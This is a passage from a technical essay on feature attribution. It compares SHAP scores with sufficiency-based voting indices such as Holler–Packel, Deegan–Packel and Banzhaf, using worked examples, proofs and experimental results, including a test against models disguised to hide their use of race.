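|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
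| Average output | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Learning that C is 0 lowers the average by 1/8 when we know nothing else and by 1/4 when we know only A. Once we know B, it changes nothing. C's SHAP score is therefore

1/3 × (−1/8) + 1/6 × (−1/4) = −1/12

A scores 5/12 and B scores 7/24.

C = 0 makes a positive output less likely on average. The SHAP score measures changes in that average, not guarantees, so C gets a nonzero score where Huang and Marques-Silva would expect zero. C is not a null player in the averaging game, so its score violates no axiom. The score also does little harm here, because it is the smallest in absolute value and its minus sign correctly shows that C's value counts against the prediction.

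### When the deciding feature scores zero

Other examples are harder to defend. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier that outputs x<sub>2</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>3</sub> if x<sub>1</sub> = 0. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>} and {x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>}, so all three features are relevant. But x<sub>1</sub> scores zero. Learning x<sub>1</sub> raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when we know only x<sub>2</sub>, lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 when we know only x<sub>3</sub>, and changes nothing when we know both or neither, so the effects cancel. At (1, 0, 1), x<sub>3</sub> is irrelevant but scores 1/8.

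*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features that is four or more, there is a yes-or-no classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

For models that output numbers, two features are enough. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give this example.

| | x<sub>2</sub> = 0 | x<sub>2</sub> = 1 |
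|---|---|---|
| x<sub>1</sub> = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x<sub>1</sub> = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x<sub>1</sub> alone fixes the output at 1. But its SHAP score is 0, because learning x<sub>1</sub> raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when x<sub>2</sub> is unknown and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when x<sub>2</sub> is known, and these changes cancel. x<sub>2</sub> scores 1/4. With a baseline of (0, 0), x<sub>2</sub> still scores higher, at 1 compared with 1/2 for x<sub>1</sub>. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalises the example by replacing the top row with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Then x<sub>1</sub> still scores 0 and x<sub>2</sub> scores α, which can be as large as we like.

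The reply about averages still applies, because these scores correctly describe how the average moves. But anyone who read a zero score as meaning that x<sub>1</sub> did not matter would be badly wrong, and a chart of the scores would not show that two effects had cancelled. The objection is therefore valid against a common way of reading SHAP scores, but not against the calculation.

Huang and Marques-Silva also found a problem with the SHAP program, which only estimates the scores. On six small datasets with yes-or-no features, it ranked all the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of 3,200 predictions.

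### Sufficient sets as winning coalitions

The remedy is to change the value function so that v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set, meaning that fixing its features guarantees the model's output, and 0 if it is not. This gives a simple game, as in voting. The set of all features wins, the empty set loses unless the model always gives the same output, and adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. A feature has a swing when adding it to an insufficient set makes that set sufficient.

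At (1, 1, 0), the winning coalitions are AB and ABC. C is a null player, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values both give 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 0 to C. At (1, 1, 1), the game is the committee [51; 50, 49, 1].

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley values for sufficiency (A, B, C) | SHAP scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | AB, AC | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 |
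| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | AB | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5/12, 7/24, −1/12 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 | −11/24, 1/24, 1/24 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | A, BC | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −5/24, −1/12, −1/12 |

The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show that C = 0 counted against the output at (1, 1, 0). They also depend only on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, not on how likely it makes the prediction. If a model has 50 features and its prediction is guaranteed only when all 50 are fixed, each feature scores 1/50, even if one of them determines the result for 99% of inputs.

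### Which sufficient sets to count

Voting theorists have proposed many indices besides Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, and some count only minimal winning coalitions. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these to minimal sufficient sets, which logicians call abductive explanations. The *Holler–Packel* score is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. The *Deegan–Packel* score splits one point per set equally among the features in that set. The paper also adds a *Responsibility* score from the study of causation, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set containing the feature.

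Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, extended the list to indices that use all sufficient sets, including Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston. A feature is critical to a sufficient set if removing it makes the set insufficient. The Johnston score divides one point equally among the critical features of each sufficient set that has any.

Biradar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant meets at least one of three conditions: being over 20 and wanting the loan for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets all three, so the minimal sufficient sets are age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. The table gives each feature's share of the total under the six scores.

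| Score | Age and purpose (each) | Credit score and balance (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Deegan–Packel | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Responsibility | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Banzhaf | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Johnston | 7.1% | 42.9% |

The Holler–Packel index does not distinguish a feature that is sufficient alone from one that needs others, and it can even rank the second above the first. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 each belong to two sets and feature 1 to only one, so feature 1 ranks below them although it guarantees the prediction alone. Its Shapley value is 17/21, compared with 3/70 for feature 2.

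The Responsibility score fails in the opposite way, because it depends only on the size of the smallest sufficient set containing a feature. Suppose that features 1 and 8 are sufficient together, and that feature 2 is sufficient with any two of five other features. Feature 2 belongs to ten minimal sets and feature 1 to only one, but feature 2's Responsibility score is 1/3 and feature 1's is 1/2. The Shapley value is higher for feature 2 (about 0.36) than for feature 1 (about 0.19).

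All six scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones, and none changes if we rename the classes. A *contrastive set* is a set of features that can change the prediction if we let them vary and keep the rest fixed, so it corresponds to a coalition that can block a proposal. Létoffé and colleagues prove that Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores stay the same whether we compute them from contrastive sets or from sets that guarantee the prediction, as they do in voting. The other four scores can change when we switch between the two kinds of set.

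For example, suppose the output is 1 when x<sub>1</sub> is 1 and either x<sub>2</sub> is 1 or both x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> are. When all four are 1, the Deegan–Packel scores of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are 5/6 and 1/2 with minimal sufficient sets, but 1 each with minimal contrastive sets. Anyone choosing one of these scores must therefore also decide which kind of set to count.

### Why some totals are impossible

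Biradar and colleagues prove that Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel are each the only score that meets four conditions, three of which are the same for both. Scores must not depend on the order of the features, irrelevant features must score zero, and scores must satisfy *minimal monotonicity*. This means that if a feature's minimal sufficient sets in one model include all those it has in another, its score in the first model must be at least as high as in the second, and if the sets are identical, the scores must be too. The fourth condition sets the total of the scores, which for Deegan–Packel is the number of minimal sufficient sets.

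Biradar and colleagues show that scores meeting the other three conditions cannot always total 1. If a classifier's output is A, and A is 1, the only minimal sufficient set is {A}, so A must score 1. If the output is instead "A or B", and both are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}. The only one containing A is still {A}, so A must again score 1. By the same argument B scores 1, and the total is 2.

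The Shapley values for sufficiency always add up to 1, so they must violate one of the conditions. They violate minimal monotonicity, because A's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when B becomes an alternative. Létoffé and colleagues use a version of minimal monotonicity that only compares two features within the same model, and they list the Shapley score as satisfying it. Whether A should keep its full score when an alternative appears is much the same question as whether voters have a fixed amount of power to share.

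### A test with a disguised model

Biradar and colleagues tested their three scores on models built to mislead SHAP, using an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2020. Such a model first checks whether an input looks like real data. If so, its output depends on a sensitive feature such as race; otherwise, it depends on harmless features. Methods that probe the model with artificial inputs therefore measure mostly the harmless behaviour.

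The table shows how often each score ranked the sensitive feature first. The Compas dataset describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants.

| Dataset and sensitive feature | SHAP | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, race | 42% | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| German Credit, gender | 0% | 87% | 87% | 93% |

Responsibility has the highest figures partly because it produces many ties. On Compas, it also ranked each of the two harmless features first in about 61% of cases. An auditor would see race at the top, but often tied with features that had nothing to do with the decision. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel ranked each harmless feature first in only about 15% of cases, so their results are more informative.

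### Corrected SHAP scores

Huang and Marques-Silva first concluded that Shapley values themselves were inadequate for explaining models. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues blamed the value function instead and proposed two ways to change it.

The milder change replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 if it differs, then averages as before. The scores then no longer depend on class numbers, which are often arbitrary labels. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a tree with four yes-or-no features and classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 8. It predicts class 1 exactly when x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are both 1. When all four features are 1, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> have SHAP scores of 0, even though they alone decide the class, while x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> score −1/24 and −5/24. After the change,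 x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> score 3/8 each and the others score 0.

Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from earlier work. The SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified program never did. They chose trees on which SHAP was known to fail, so this result is little evidence of how often it fails on ordinary models. The change also has no effect on a yes-or-no classifier whose present output is 1, because the model's output is already 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so C would still score −1/12 at (1, 1, 0).

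The stronger change uses the sufficiency game, whose Shapley value Létoffé and colleagues prove is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. This guarantee makes the scores harder to compute. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute when features are independent, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A correct score would be enough to decide relevance, so computing it must be at least as hard. Huang and Marques-Silva had already used this argument in 2023 to show that no score that respects relevance can be computed quickly on such circuits unless P = NP. With a complete table of the model's outputs, the calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that size.

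For models that output numbers, the scores also depend on a chosen tolerance, the largest difference at which two outputs count as similar. In the two-feature example with outputs of −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1, any tolerance below 1/2 gives x<sub>1</sub> the whole score. With a tolerance of at least 1/2 but less than 3/2, fixing x<sub>2</sub> also guarantees a similar output, and each feature gets 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at exactly 1/2 and still call x<sub>2</sub> irrelevant, although their definition would count 3/2 as similar to 1.

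### Credit for partial guarantees

In the sufficiency game, a set of features that rules out all but one of the inputs with a different prediction has the same value as the empty set. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) try to correct this in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* with a value function that gives a set credit for every *adversarial example* it excludes. An adversarial example here is an input with a different prediction that changes as few features as possible.

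They start from the minimal contrastive sets. Each such set Y has a weight w(Y), the number of inputs that change exactly the features in Y and get a different prediction. Fixing any feature in Y excludes all of these inputs. If there are k minimal contrastive sets, then

v(S) = (1/k) × sum of w(Y), over all Y that share a feature with S

The credit for each Y goes to whichever of its features arrives first. By additivity, we can score each Y separately and add up the results. If Y has y features, each of them gets

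Shapley: w(Y)/(k × y)

Banzhaf: w(Y)/(k × 2<sup>y−1</sup>)

At (1, 1, 1), our classifier's minimal contrastive sets are {A} and {B, C}. {A} covers the input (0, 1, 1) and {B, C} covers (1, 0, 0), so both weights are 1. Both indices give 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. The indices differ only when a contrastive set has three or more features.

These scores are also zero for irrelevant features and no others, but a feature in every sufficient set can rank below one that is missing from some. If {B, C} covered five inputs instead of one, as it might if B and C had more possible values, B and C would score 5/4 each and A would still score 1/2, ranking last despite its veto. The program accompanying the paper reduces this effect by using the proportion, rather than the number, of changed inputs that get a different prediction.

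The main advantage is speed on decision trees, where the number of minimal contrastive sets grows polynomially with the number of paths, while the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially. Huang and colleagues construct trees from repeated blocks of three features. Each block adds two minimal contrastive sets and doubles the number of minimal sufficient sets, so a tree with 20 blocks has 40 of the former and more than a million of the latter.

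In experiments, the new scores took 0.006 seconds per prediction to compute for a tree trained on the Adult census data, compared with 0.020 seconds for Deegan–Packel scores. The new scores were no longer faster on ensembles of boosted trees. On the Vehicle dataset, they took 493 seconds, while Deegan–Packel scores took 433 seconds and SHAP took 0.001 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also compared rankings using *rank-biased overlap*, which gives most weight to agreement at the top of two lists. With their settings, identical top-five lists score 0.97. The overlap between the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of the new scores averaged at least 0.95 on nine of the ten datasets. The overlap of these versions with the ranking by absolute SHAP scores averaged between 0.11 and 0.65. The choice of value function therefore changed the rankings much more than the choice of index.

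### Checking guarantees on a sample

Proving that a set of features is sufficient is slow for a large model, and estimating a Shapley value requires many such checks. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva and colleagues instead check sufficiency against a sample of inputs. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the input being explained on those features gets the same prediction. Their program, nuSHAP, shuffles the features many times and records how often each one is the pivot.

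The comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP covered eleven datasets and used the same sampled inputs for both. The table gives results for five of the datasets. The overlap is measured against the ranking by absolute SHAP scores.

| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | less than 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
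| COIL 2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's scores were misleading in almost all the tests. With the settings they used, the overlap could not exceed 1 − 1/2<sup>5</sup> = 0.97 for five or more features, or 0.94 for the four features of Iris. This explains why it never reached 1, which they find surprising. Some predictions on Iris and two other datasets reached these limits.

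Low overlap between the two methods does not show which one is wrong. The guarantee behind nuSHAP also holds only for the sample. The MNIST samples averaged about 2,900 images, and a few pixels could easily be enough to separate one image from all the sampled images with other predictions. Those pixels would count as sufficient, although many images outside the sample might share them and get a different prediction. nuSHAP can therefore credit features that are irrelevant to the model and miss relevant ones.

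### Impossible inputs and unanswered questions

In 2020, I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional averaging can credit features that the model ignores, while marginal averaging relies on combinations of feature values that never occur. They argued that the available solutions add complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. Létoffé and colleagues attribute most of a list of earlier criticisms, including this one, to existing programs and not to the theory. That explanation does not fit Kumar's objection, which applies equally to exact scores.

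If a sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every combination of values, a feature that the model ignores always scores zero, but the scores then depend on impossible combinations too. Suppose that C always equals A in the data, and consider our classifier at (1, 1, 1). If the guarantee must hold for all eight combinations, A, B and C score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If it must hold only for combinations that occur, A alone is sufficient and so is C, because each determines the other, and the scores become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. This is the same choice as between marginal and conditional averaging. Checking sufficiency on real cases, as a sample-based method can, amounts to choosing the conditional option.

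In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores satisfying efficiency and additivity, as SHAP scores do, can be no better than guessing at showing how changing a feature would affect a prediction. The result holds for sufficiently rich classes of models.

A model with a single feature shows the difficulty. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and outputs 0.6 for an applicant and 0.5 on average. Efficiency requires income's score to be 0.1. A slightly higher income might raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, but the score would be 0.1 in all three cases. Switching to the Banzhaf value does not help, because it equals the Shapley value when there is only one feature. Using sufficiency does not help either, because income then scores 1 whenever the model can give a different prediction.

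Minimal contrastive sets are more useful here because they identify features whose change can reverse a decision. At (1, 1, 0), they show that changing either A or B can turn the output to 0. When a feature has many possible values, they do not show which new values would work, nor do they show how much a numerical output would change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. For the loan applicant, that means entering a higher income and checking whether the output rises.
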